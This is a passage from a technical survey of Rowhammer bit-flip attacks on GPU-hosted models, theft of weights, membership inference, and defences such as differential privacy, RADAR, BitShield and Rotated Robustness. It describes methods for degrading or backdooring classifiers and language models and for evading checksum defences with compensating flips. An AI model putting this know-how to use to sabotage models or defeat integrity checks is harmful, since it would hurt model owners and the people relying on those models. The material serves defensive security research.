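All the successful GPU attacks described here were on cards with GDDR6 memory, but not every GDDR6 card was vulnerable. GPUThor reports no flips in the one gigabyte tested on each of the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30, the last of which uses HBM2 memory instead. According to CyberInsider, Nvidia also said that the same patterns produced no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. Tom's Hardware reports that GDDR7 cards withstood the attacks published earlier in 2026.

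These results are reassuring, but they don't prove that the other cards are safe. GPUThor is built around the defences of one generation of GDDR6 cards, and other cards may have defences that require a different approach. The A6000 itself once looked fairly resistant, with only eight flips found in four banks. Newer memory types such as HBM3 and GDDR7 correct some errors inside the memory chip, which protects the data but can hide a weakness from testers.

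The A100 is the most important uncertain case, because many companies have used this data-centre card for large models. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip would still allow a takeover there, since the card's error correction is no stronger. But they give no evidence that Rowhammer can cause flips on an A100, and *GPUHammer* had found none in four banks of one such card. The Next Web treats the question as open, which seems right. For now, the hospital's classifier would be at greater risk on an RTX A6000 in a shared workstation than a large language model would be on data-centre cards.

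### Nvidia's advice

Nvidia published its first notice on 9 July 2025, according to *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (Nussbacher, 2025), which relays a report from The Register. The notice advised customers to protect their cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* describes the main measure as enabling error correction on workstation and data-centre cards of several generations.

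Many owners had a reason to leave error-correcting code (ECC) off. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, and it also takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Those losses are small for a hospital but matter more to a company that rents out thousands of cards.

The Next Web reports that the second notice came out on 21 August 2026. According to OSG, Nvidia now tells customers to combine error correction with the IOMMU rather than treat it as a complete defence. Nvidia also recommends data-centre products for systems that need more assurance, and says a driver update alone can't fully fix a hardware fault. It says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the main computer. The GPUThor results partly support this, since the IOMMU stopped the attack that used detected errors but not the one that used the undetected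 triple flip.

### Getting onto the machine

All these attacks require co-location, but how close the attacker's program must be to the model depends on the goal. To flip bits in another user's weights, the attacker needs data in the same memory bank as those weights, which time-shared cards can allow. Nvidia offers a way to divide a card's memory between customers, and a confidential-computing mode that gives a whole card to one customer. *GPUHammer* notes that either prevents the sharing its attack needs.

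An attacker can take over the computer through an ordinary account that can run programs on the card, or through malicious software that a legitimate user installs by mistake. The card doesn't need to have a second user. A hospital that never rents out its server could still be exposed if a researcher there downloaded an infected software package. The malicious program would start with the researcher's limited rights and could use Rowhammer to gain full control.

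Attackers usually have easier options, such as a stolen administrator password or an unpatched fault in the operating system. That may be one reason why nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack in the wild. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, though, because flips in memory leave few traces after a restart and few owners look for them. The release of GPUThor's code, planned for 15 November 2026, would let less skilled attackers try the method on the same cards.

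## What do stolen weights add that an attacker could not get without them?

An attacker who only wants to ruin a model may not need its weights. In November 2026, Abumandour and colleagues described an attack that needs only the architecture and made ten different models no more accurate than random guessing. The weights still matter to an attacker who wants to hide the damage, choose the errors, or reconstruct training images by solving equations. Researchers disagree about whether the weights reveal anything useful for membership inference that the model's answers don't.

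### Was this scan in the training data?

Suppose an attacker has a person's X-ray and wants to know whether the hospital trained its classifier on it. Training lowers the loss on the training images, so a low loss on this X-ray is a hint that the hospital used it. But the loss may also be low because the X-ray is easy to classify. The attacker therefore estimates what the loss would have been if the classifier hadn't been trained on this X-ray, for example by training several similar classifiers on public X-rays.

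Suppose the hospital's classifier has a loss of 0.05 on each of two scans. Classifiers trained without the first scan typically have a loss of 0.9 on it, which suggests that the hospital trained on it. Classifiers trained without the second scan have a loss of 0.06 on it, so the hospital's low loss is almost no evidence that it trained on that scan.

In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues argued that a comparison of this kind is the best possible test, and that an attacker who knows the loss gains nothing more from the weights. They assumed that training is partly random and ends at the weights $\theta$ with a probability proportional to

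$$e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)/T}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the total loss on the training set and $T$ describes how random the training is. Adding a scan $x$ to the training set adds its loss, $\ell(\theta, x)$, to the total. The effect on the probability of getting the stolen weights is then

$$\frac{\Pr(\theta \text{ if } x \text{ was used})}{\Pr(\theta \text{ if } x \text{ was not used})} = e^{(\tau(x) - \ell(\theta, x))/T}$$

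Here $\tau(x)$ is a kind of average of the scan's loss over models trained without it. If $T$ is 0.25 and this average is 0.9, the stolen weights are about 30 times as likely if the hospital used the first scan as if it didn't. An attacker who started with even odds would be 97% sure that the hospital used it. For the second scan, the ratio is 1.04. The weights enter the formula only through the loss, so an outsider who could get the loss from the model's answers would do just as well as a thief.

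Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) show in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that this conclusion fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, in which each step uses only a few randomly chosen examples. Under the 2019 assumption, any two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely. But in stochastic gradient descent, the random choice of examples can push the weights further in some directions than in others. Suri and colleagues conclude that the best possible test does require the weights.

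Their own test, the Inverse Hessian Attack, uses the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, $H$, is a table that records how fast each weight's slope changes as each weight changes. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on one example, the product

$$H^{-1} g$$

estimates, up to a constant factor, how far the final weights would move if the developer left that example out. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss curves steeply along the first (a curvature of 10) and gently along the second (0.1). One example has the gradient (0.1, 0) and another has (0, 0.1). Leaving out the first would move the weights by 0.01 units, and leaving out the second would move them by 1 unit. The two examples could have exactly the same loss, so an attacker who saw only the loss would miss this difference.

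A full Hessian for a network with ResNet18's 11.2 million parameters would have about 125 trillion entries, so the attack calculates the product without writing out the full matrix. The Hessian of the training loss also depends on the training data, which an owner checking their own model can use but a thief would have to approximate with similar public data. Suri and colleagues write only that auditors and adversaries "may be able to benefit from access to model parameters".

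### What the thief gains in practice

Even if an attacker needed only the loss, they might not be able to get it without the weights. The loss depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, and the hospital's online service might return only "tumour" or "no tumour". Someone with the weights can calculate the exact loss for any scan. Similarly, a chat service may show users a language model's text but not the probability of each token, which someone with the weights can calculate.

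The thief can also prompt the model as often as they like. In the earlier example, the thief needed 459 tries for a 99% chance of producing a memorised patient number at least once, so doing this for 1,000 patients would take 459,000 prompts. An online service could limit or log the prompts, ban the account or filter out replies that contain patient numbers, but it can't do this with a stolen copy. Some outsiders get past these measures, as the early extraction attacks on ChatGPT showed, so stolen weights mainly make this kind of attack easier, more thorough and less likely to be noticed.

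Reconstruction depends on the weights much more directly. The attacks on image classifiers try to solve an equation for images that would account for the weights, so an attacker cannot run them without the weights.

### Flipping bits without aiming

The simplest bit-flip attacker knows nothing about the model and can't control which bits flip. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) simulated such an attacker against a version of VGG16 with 138 million 32-bit floating-point parameters. They took the positions of weak cells from a database covering 12 sets of memory chips and ran 25 attacks on each set, with up to 300 rounds of hammering per attack. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier lost more than a tenth of its accuracy. On average, 15.6 of the 25 attacks on each set succeeded, with a range of 1 to 24. Only six of the 300 attacks crashed the program.

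In almost half of VGG16's weights, flipping the top exponent bit, one of the 32 bits in each weight, seriously damages the model. Hong and colleagues therefore estimate that at least 1.3% of random bit flips in VGG16 would do serious damage.

Quantisation removes most of these easy targets. When Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 random bits in each of six 8-bit convolutional networks, the median accuracy of five hardly changed. The same number of random flips reduced four quantised language models to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs. An attacker without the weights therefore needs some other way to find good targets in a quantised model.

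### Working from part of the weights

An attacker may have recovered only some of the weights, as in *DeepSteal*. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) shows that some of the weights can be enough to find bits that damage the model when flipped, even without sample images.

The attacker fills in missing bits with the values that bring each weight closest to zero, because most weights in a trained network are close to zero. If they know only that an 8-bit weight starts with 001, they guess 00100000, or 32. The attacker then picks the filter (a small group of weights in a convolutional layer) whose weights are largest for its size, and flips the sign bit of its largest weight. For example, this turns a weight stored as 120 into −8, which nearly removes it. The method assumes that filters with large weights contribute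 most to the network's answers.

With 80% of the weights recovered, 20 bit flips reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 from about 70% to between 8% and 9%. With 60% recovered, the same number of flips left it at 50%. Larger networks were more resistant. With 60% of its weights recovered, ResNet50 still had an accuracy of about 40% after 100 flips.

Ghavami and colleagues also tried the usual gradient-guided search on a ResNet50 with 90% of its weights recovered. It lowered accuracy by at most 2% after 100 flips, whereas their own method lowered it by 44% with 20. The comparison puts the gradient search at a disadvantage because they filled in the missing bits with random values. It might do better on a substitute model trained as *DeepSteal* describes. Either way, an attacker can ruin a classifier using a copy with many gaps.

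### Flipping the instructions instead

Some owners compile their models into machine code for a particular processor. The resulting program contains instructions as well as weights, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, attack the instructions. A single bit flip can, for example, make a loop stop too early or make every part of a calculation write its result to the same place in memory. The program then calculates incorrectly even though its weights are unchanged.

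A compiled model's instructions depend on the architecture and the compiler, and hardly at all on the weights. An attacker can therefore look for damaging bit flips in other models with the same architecture. Chen and colleagues trained ten such models on random noise with arbitrary labels, compiled them, and searched for flips that reduced all ten to guessing. About 70% of the bits they found had the same effect on the victim's program, compared with about 2% of bits chosen at random. The search took about 41 hours per program, but the results apply to every model with that architecture and compiler.

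They then tested the attack with real Rowhammer flips in DDR4 memory. They attacked nine compiled classifiers five times each and needed an average of 1.4 flips to reduce a classifier to guessing. The first flip was enough in 71% of attacks, and none of the programs crashed. Breaking quantised classifiers took only 1.4 to 1.6 flips on average, so quantisation gave little protection.

Many of these flips make a classifier give the same answer to almost every image, but the attacker can't reliably choose which answer. In a ResNet50 trained on pictures of clothing, flipping any one of 8,543 damaging bits pushed the model towards the same one of the ten classes, while for at least one other class there were no such bits. At the hospital, a flip might make the classifier call every scan healthy or find a tumour in every scan, and an attacker without the weights wouldn't know in advance which.

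### The few numbers that stay precise

Many models are never compiled this way and instead run inside general-purpose software such as PyTorch. CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, also works on these models. It targets the small groups of biases or normalisation weights that a quantised model keeps at high precision.

These numbers are easy to damage because of how quantised models do arithmetic. An 8-bit layer multiplies integers together and adds the products up in a 32-bit running total. So that it can add the bias directly to this total, the program stores the bias as a 32-bit integer in the same units. If one unit is worth $s$, flipping bit $k$ changes the bias by

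$$\Delta b = \pm s \cdot 2^k$$

Suppose the weights have a scale of 0.005 and the inputs a scale of 0.02, so $s$ is 0.0001. Flipping a bit in one of the 8-bit weights changes it by at most 0.64, while flipping bit 20 of the bias changes it by about 105. If the layer's outputs normally lie between about −2.5 and 2.5, flipping any of the bias's top 17 bits would move an output of zero outside that range.

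The layer adds the same bias to every output of a channel (the results from one filter), so a large enough error in the bias pushes the whole channel to its limit, whatever the input. The attacker doesn't need to know the bias, because its value affects only the direction of the change. In a language model, each normalisation weight rescales one of the numbers that pass through a layer, and does so for every token.

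In software tests on ResNet18, a single random bit flip in the high-precision numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one in the 8-bit weights typically did not lower it.

Abumandour and colleagues then flipped random bits in these groups one at a time, up to 32 flips for the six convolutional networks and 64 for the four language models. They counted a run as successful when the model did no better than always giving the most common answer. They first assumed that every chosen bit would flip, which they call ideal placement. Under that assumption, at least 89.8% of runs succeeded on every convolutional network and at least 81.5% on every language model. The typical successful run needed no more than 14 flips on any convolutional network and no more than 24 on any language model.

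### Why a bigger target helps

A shortage of weak cells is less of an obstacle to CoarseHammer, because it accepts a flip in any of thousands of bits. Suppose the attacker has searched $m$ pages of memory, and each cell in them has a probability $p$ of being weak enough to flip. If the $L$ target bits are spread over $C$ pages of the model, the chance of landing at least one flip is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{mL/C}$$

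In a gigabyte of very resistant memory, with 262,144 pages and one weak cell in every 100 million, the chance of finding a weak cell for one particular bit is about 0.26%. If each target page contains 1,000 acceptable bits (about 31 biases), the chance rises to about 93%. For the six convolutional networks, Abumandour and colleagues calculate chances between 94.8% and almost 100%.

They compared CoarseHammer with three earlier attacks on simulated memory of this kind. Two, the original gradient-guided search and *DeepHammer*, had all the weights, and the third, Ghavami and colleagues' method, had 90% of the weight bits. None of the three reduced any network to guessing, but CoarseHammer did so in up to 84% of runs. *DeepHammer* landed more flips, but they did less damage. When they counted any loss of a tenth of a network's accuracy as a success, *DeepHammer* did better than CoarseHammer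 in four of the 24 combinations of network and memory.

Stolen weights could still help someone who wants to wreck a model. The earlier attacks mostly pick bits in the 8-bit weights, but an attacker with a stolen copy could also search the high-precision numbers, as *SBFA* did for language models. That attacker should do at least as well as CoarseHammer. But the comparison shows that choosing the right part of the model can matter more than knowing its weights.

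### CoarseHammer on a real machine

The researchers also ran the attack on a desktop computer with up-to-date software and memory with a built-in defence against Rowhammer. They did this without using the model file. They worked out from the architecture when the program would load the target numbers, and got the system to store some of them in pages with weak cells. The table shows the results with 16 such pages.

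| Model | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Accuracy from guessing | Average flips landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 64.2 |
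| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 66.3 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 67.0 |

Attacks landed far more flips in the language models because the targeted numbers fill whole pages, which also makes these models easier to hit than the smallest networks. When only four weak pages were available, fewer than half of the attacks on ResNet8 and the small speech recogniser DS-CNN landed any flips. Stray flips crashed the program in fewer than 3% of attacks on the convolutional networks and in none on the language models.

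These models ran in the computer's main memory and had at most 3.8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't establish that CoarseHammer would work on a graphics processor or on a much larger model. Some specialised chips keep their high-precision numbers in on-chip memory, where this Rowhammer attack can't reach them. The attacker also still needs to run code on the same machine as the model and know its architecture, although many owners publish the architecture or use a standard one.

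CoarseHammer's targets don't go out of date, which is a clear advantage over an attack planned on a stolen copy. Abumandour and colleagues kept training the six convolutional networks for 50 passes over the data, and flipped up to four bits at the start of each pass. The training changed as many as 40% of the 8-bit weights. On four of the networks, every run still ended with the network guessing. ResNet18 and ResNet50 partly recovered between flips, but 92% and 44% of their runs, respectively, also reached that point. A thief whose copy of the hospital's model was several months old could use the same targets.

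### A public model as a stand-in

Many owners start from a public model, which an attacker can download instead of stealing anything. Almalky and colleagues say that Invisible Hands, their attack on language models, requires no knowledge of the weights, by which they mean the victim's own weights. The attacker still needs a public model with the same architecture and the ability to flip exact bits in the victim's model.

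The attacker runs some public text through the downloaded model and finds the layer that most changes the spread of the numbers passing through it. Within that layer, each weight gets a score:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert A_j \rVert$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\lVert A_j \rVert$ measures the size of the inputs it multiplies. The score is high when a large weight multiplies large inputs, which fits the earlier finding that fatal bits cluster around unusually large inputs. The attacker tries flipping the top bit of each of the highest-scoring weights on the downloaded copy and keeps the flip that works best. Because the method needs no gradients, it uses about half as much memory as the usual search.

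Sixteen or fewer flips pushed each 8-bit model's perplexity above 100. Among the 4-bit models, Llama 2 7B needed one flip and Mistral 7B needed 24. The method chose nearly the same weights with each of four public datasets. Almalky and colleagues conclude that the weak points are a property of the architecture and would remain after fine-tuning, but they didn't test this directly, because their experiments changed the data and the task, not the victim's weights.

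Wang and colleagues provide better evidence. Developers often build vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on top of a public language model. The researchers chose 64 bits in each of three language models. They then flipped the bits in the same positions in nine vision-language models, three built on each language model, without searching for new ones. The weights in those positions could differ from those in the original language model. The table shows how many of the 64 flips, made one at a time, at least halved a vision-language model's accuracy. Each range covers the three vision-language models built on the same language model.

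| Public language model | Bits chosen with GenBFA's method | Bits chosen with Rakin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62–63 | 33–46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 5–6 |

For Llama and Mistral, a public language model was therefore an excellent substitute for the stolen weights if the attacker used the right search method. Gemma was again the hardest to damage. The flips look more destructive here than in the original Llama 2, probably because the picture questions were open-ended, so a damaged model couldn't score by guessing.

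Wang and colleagues simulated the faults and didn't measure how far the weights had moved from the public model's. Flipping bits chosen in advance might work less well on a model whose owner had trained it much further.

Earlier evidence for image classifiers is mixed. Hong and colleagues copied the first ten layers of a public ImageNet network into a new classifier, kept them fixed and trained the remaining layers to recognise traffic signs or flowers. Every vulnerable weight they found in the fixed layers of the public network was also vulnerable in the new classifier, as expected, since the weights were identical. In the retrained layers, more than half of the public network's vulnerable weights were still vulnerable. But almost half of all weights in these 32-bit networks are vulnerable, so much of that overlap could be coincidence.

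A public model does not help the attacker if the hospital trained its classifier from scratch, because weights in the same position in the two models would be unrelated, as they are between a model and its distilled copy. The attacker would then need a stolen copy of the classifier, a compiled program or a method like CoarseHammer.

### Errors the attacker chooses

None of the experiments described in this section planted a hidden trojan without the victim's weights. The closest is a variant of Invisible Hands designed to make a language model always choose option C in multiple-choice questions. Two bit flips raised its success rate on Llama 2 7B from 25% to 100%. But the attacker needed questions from the test to choose the flips, and a model that always answers C would be easy to notice.

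A trojan like OneFlip requires much more precise information, because the attacker has to fit the trigger to one particular weight. An attacker using CoarseHammer doesn't know what a flip will do until it has happened. They might cause a chosen error by luck, but they could check that the other answers had stayed the same only by testing the damaged model where its owner could see.

A public base model only partly fills this gap. Developers who adapt an image classifier to a new task usually replace its last layer, because the classes are different. The public network might recognise cats and cars, but it wouldn't have a weight connected to "no tumour". An attacker could still work out how the earlier layers respond to a trigger, but would have to guess how the new last layer responds.

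The hospital's letter-writing model might be easier to attack. If the hospital trained only an adapter and left the base model unchanged, anyone could download the exact base weights and use them to plan a targeted attack like the one in *TFL*. The adapter might change the effect of the bit flips, though, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Almalky and colleagues tested a hidden attack of this kind.

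An attacker who knows a model's weights and can flip specific bits can also control the damage, which Hong and colleagues say can range from a minor loss of accuracy to a catastrophic one. A classifier that missed a few more tumours each month could do harm for much longer than one that had plainly stopped working. But Hong and colleagues also note that knowing the weights is almost worthless to an attacker who can't choose which bits flip. Flipping precisely chosen bits remains difficult in real memory.

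For extracting training data, by contrast, a public base model is no substitute for the stolen weights, because it wasn't trained on the hospital's letters and so can't have memorised them. A thief who wants the letters needs the fine-tuned weights or the adapter, or has to get the text out through the hospital's own service.

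## What can a model's owner do before and after a theft?

The owner can't take back anything that a stolen copy reveals about the training data, so the hospital has to protect its patients before a theft by limiting what the weights contain. It can do more about bit-flip attacks after a theft, because it can still check, rearrange or replace the model on its server, and the attacker's list of target bits works only if it still matches that model.

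### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits how much any one example can change the resulting model. Because training involves random choices, the same data can produce many different sets of weights. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example, and any collection $S$ of possible weights,

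$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, adding or removing one patient's scan barely changes the probability of any outcome. The constant $\delta$, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions.

The guarantee applies to the weights themselves, and therefore to anything a thief calculates from them, including by methods that nobody has invented yet.

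If we ignore $\delta$, the weights can raise the odds that a particular scan was in the training data by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, this factor is about 7.4, so a thief who starts with even odds can become at most 88% sure. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the limit rises to 99.97%. Real attacks may fall far short of these limits, but the limit at $\varepsilon = 8$ is too high to rule out a successful attack.

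The same inequality limits a thief's chance of guessing a secret in text. Suppose one letter contains a random nine-digit patient number that appears nowhere else. Without that letter in the training data, a thief's best guess would have about a 1 in 1 billion chance of being right. With $\varepsilon$ at 2, including the letter can raise that chance to about 1 in 135 million. In the earlier example without differential privacy, the stolen model produced the number 1% of the time.

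### Clipping and noise

The standard method, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), changes the training step. The program calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ examples in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$, and adds random noise to the total:

$$\frac{1}{B} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2) \right)$$

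Here $\mathcal{N}$ is noise drawn separately for every weight, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. Each example's gradient then has a length of at most 1, and the noise is large enough to hide a contribution of that size.

A pattern shared by hundreds of scans survives the noise, because the scans' contributions add up while the noise stays the same. In a batch of 1,000 with $\sigma$ at 1, the noise in the average is about 0.001 per weight. In a batch of 10 it is about 0.1, which can hide the pattern. A hospital with 300 scans therefore loses much more accuracy than one with 300,000. Clipping also shrinks the large gradients of unusual scans the most, so accuracy may fall most for patients with rare conditions.

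Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, gives an idea of how much capability a language model loses when it is trained with differential privacy. Google trained all of the model's 1 billion parameters this way, keeping $\varepsilon$ to at most 2. It found no detectable memorisation when it gave the model 50 tokens from training documents and compared the output with the next 50. But the model was only about as capable as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

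VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but the data may contain more than that about one person. If a patient's number appears in five sequences, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that number can be as high as 10. The upper limit on the thief's chance of guessing it then rises from 1 in 135 million to about 1 in 45,000. The hospital should therefore treat all of a patient's letters as one example. It could also start from a public model and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on its own letters, which would keep most of the public model's general language ability.

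### Duplicates and unlearning

Removing duplicates from the training data requires far fewer resources. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a public collection of web text. Models trained on the deduplicated text produced memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of quality.

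Removing duplicates lowers the average risk but doesn't guarantee protection for any particular record. A letter that appears once can still be memorised, especially if the hospital trains on it several times. Five different letters to one patient would also all stay in the training data, even though they contain the same patient number.

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data. The hospital might use it when a patient withdraws consent. It can protect that patient if the model is stolen later, but it doesn't change a copy that a thief already has.

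Unlearning may even help a thief who has the original weights and also obtains the weights after unlearning, because the difference between the two comes largely from the deleted data. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Bertran, Tang and colleagues used such differences to recover deleted examples almost perfectly from simple models. A large network would be harder to attack this way, but the reconstruction method of Tansley and colleagues also works from a change in weights.

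### Checksums over the weights

None of these measures stops an attacker from flipping bits in the running model. The owner can detect flips by calculating a short summary of the weights in advance and comparing it with one calculated from the weights in memory while the model runs. *RADAR* (2021) does this for 8-bit networks, keeping a two-bit signature for each group of weights and suppressing any group whose signature has changed.

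Short signatures add little overhead, but an attacker who knows how they work can get around them. For example, a simplified checksum might add up the stored weights, so a group of 5, −40, 12 and 60 has a sum of 37. Flipping the top bit of −40 turns it into 88 and raises the sum to 165, which reveals the attack. If the attacker also flips the top bit of 60, turning it into −68, the sum returns to 37.

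*RADAR*'s signature is more complicated and uses a key, but Liu and Chen defeated it on the same principle. For each of three single flips that ruined a language model, one extra flip kept the signature unchanged. They assumed that the attacker knew the key, but a thief with only the weights might not know it.

In tests on a graphics processor, models using *RADAR* took 2% to 5% longer to process a prompt, but the two largest models took more than twice as long to generate each token. The original defence was designed for a different kind of hardware, so a version built for graphics processors might be faster.

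A cryptographic hash would make it practically impossible to alter the weights and keep the same signature, because nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash. But the computer has to read every weight to calculate the hash. This is quick for an 11-megabyte X-ray classifier. A large language model takes longer, so its owner might check every few minutes and accept that some wrong answers could get through between checks.

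The attacker can also tamper with the check itself. *RADAR* assumes that the attacker can't change data stored on the processor chip or corrupt the core of the operating system. The 2026 Rowhammer attacks that take over a whole computer violate the second assumption. An attacker with that much control could make the machine report the correct hash whatever its memory contained.

### BitShield

Compiled models have a similar weakness, because the checking code sits in memory beside the model. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flipped bit makes the program return before it compares checksums. The paper's defence, also called BitShield, makes the check part of the calculation so that skipping it also causes an alarm.

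The defence combines some of the numbers it needs with the correct checksum of the program's instructions, and recovers them using a checksum recalculated for each input. For example, if one of these numbers is 0110 and the checksum is 1010, flipping each bit of the number where the checksum has a 1 gives 1100, and repeating the flips restores 0110. If an attack has changed the checksum to 1011, the program gets 0111 instead, and the error spreads into the rest of the check.

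BitShield uses these numbers to judge whether the model is behaving normally. For each input, it calculates the gradient that would push the model's answer towards an even guess among all classes, and measures the gradient's size. It compares this with the smallest, largest and average sizes on the training data, and raises an alarm outside the range from

$$G_{\min} - 0.3\,(G_{\text{avg}} - G_{\min}) \quad \text{to} \quad G_{\max} + 0.3\,(G_{\max} - G_{\text{avg}})$$

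If the sizes on the training data ranged from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, the permitted range would be 1.1 to 11.5. Chen and colleagues checked two networks for false alarms with this margin and found none on ordinary test images.

In tests on simulated memory, BitShield, a defence against bit-flip attacks, reportedly stopped 97.51% of attacks and slowed the models by 2.47% on average. The 97.51% is an average across three kinds of attacker. Two of them flipped bits in the program's instructions and never succeeded. The third used the weights, as a thief would, and succeeded 7.48% of the time, compared with 96.24% without the defence. On one network, this third attacker still succeeded 24.8% of the time against the defence.

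The tests also excluded quantised models, and *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) argues that BitShield's gradient check can't work on them. An attack counted as successful only if it lowered accuracy by at least 3%. OneFlip's trojans lowered it by 0.06%, so the results don't show whether BitShield would catch one.

### Limiting the damage

An owner can also try to make bit flips less harmful without detecting them. One way is to set a range limit: the owner records the largest values each layer produces on normal data and caps later outputs at those values. If a flip turns a weight of 0.1 into 6,552 and the layer's output jumps into the thousands, the limit reduces that output to, say, 10, which is still wrong but no longer large enough to outweigh everything else.

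Cutting off large values does little for models that already do so as part of 8-bit arithmetic. Abumandour and colleagues found that one such defence, Ranger, didn't reduce CoarseHammer's success rate on any of six networks. DeepDyve, which checks a model's answers against those of a smaller one, detected the attack but couldn't restore the correct answers.

Storing weights as single bits limits the damage further, since there is no top bit worth 128 to flip. In a result that Abumandour and colleagues cite, this raised the average number of flips needed to ruin ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. But the owner has to retrain the model, and two defences that rely on one-bit numbers reduce accuracy by about 2.9% and 4.1%, according to figures that *ObfusBFA* collects.

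### Rotated Robustness

Liu and Chen designed their defence, Rotated Robustness, for language models, where a few inputs are much larger than the rest. They ran 500 random-damage trials on OPT-125M, giving each bit a 0.03% chance of flipping, as in their tests on larger models. In 26 trials (5.2%), the damage was catastrophic, with perplexity as high as 6,442. Each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits, so the chance that a single random flip would be catastrophic is far lower than 5.2%.

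The failures they traced came from weights that multiply unusually large inputs, so Rotated Robustness spreads each large input over many positions and changes the weights to match. If $X$ is a layer's input, $W$ its weights and $Q$ a rotation, then

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

because $QQ^{\top}$ cancels out. The simplest rotation in the method turns a pair of inputs $(a, b)$ into

$$\left( \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}} \right)$$

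Inputs of 6 and 0.2 become about 4.38 and 4.10, and weights of 0.5 and 0.3 become about 0.57 and 0.14. The layer's result is still 3.06. Repeating this step in a hierarchy spreads each input over more positions. An input of 6 spread over 512 positions contributes only about 0.27 to each, so if a bit flip changes one weight by 2.56, the resulting error from that input is about 0.7 instead of 15.

The owner rotates the weights once and doesn't need to retrain the model. The program must still rotate the inputs each time it runs the model. In tests on four models, this added 5.2% to 14.1% to the time for reading prompts and 0.5% to 9.8% to the time for writing each token.

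Without the protection, each of the eight models had failed after 2 to 18 chosen flips. With it, OPT-125M withstood 78 flips, a small Qwen model withstood 98, and the other six withstood all 100 that were tried. None of 1,000 random-damage trials broke any of four protected models. To recreate each of three known single-bit failures, an attacker would have had to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits.

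An older rotation method, designed to improve quantisation, gave similar protection on most of the models. Owners who use it for quantisation may therefore already have part of this protection.

Liu and Chen let the attacker see the rotated weights and run a new search on them, which makes their results more convincing. But they used only the 2019 search, and the comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that GenBFA's search would have been a harder test. Rotated Robustness also doesn't protect the scale factors or normalisation weights. CoarseHammer targets the normalisation weights, so an attacker could avoid the protected part of the model.

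### Can the owner make a stolen list of bits useless?

A hospital that discovers a theft might want to change its running model so that the thief's list of bits to flip no longer works. Training a new classifier from different random starting weights should do this, because the weights in corresponding positions would be unrelated, but it is the most expensive option.

Further training of the existing model is cheaper but less reliable. Abumandour and colleagues say it makes an attacker's list of bits to flip outdated, but they didn't test an old list on a retrained model. Other evidence suggests an old list can still work, since flipping bits that Wang and colleagues chose in Llama 2 7B also severely damaged vision-language models that developers had built by training it further. Further training may be more likely to spoil a trojan, which needs a more exact match between the weights and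 the trigger, but this is also untested.

Re-quantising the same weights probably gives little protection by itself. The earlier weight of 0.1034, stored as 21 (00010101) with a scale of 0.005, becomes 17 (00010001) with a scale of 0.006. The top bit is still 0 and in the same place, and flipping it does similar damage. Converting from 8 to 4 bits would move the bits, but a thief who knew the method could repeat it on the stolen copy.

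Rearranging the weights is more promising if the new order stays secret. In *HammerDodger* (2023), Gongye, Luo and colleagues shuffle a network's channels about once a second without changing its answers. They assume that Rowhammer needs dozens of seconds to hit a chosen weight, which will have moved by then. Shuffling ResNet-18 takes about 14 milliseconds, and the defence slows the network from 86.3 to 85.1 images a second.

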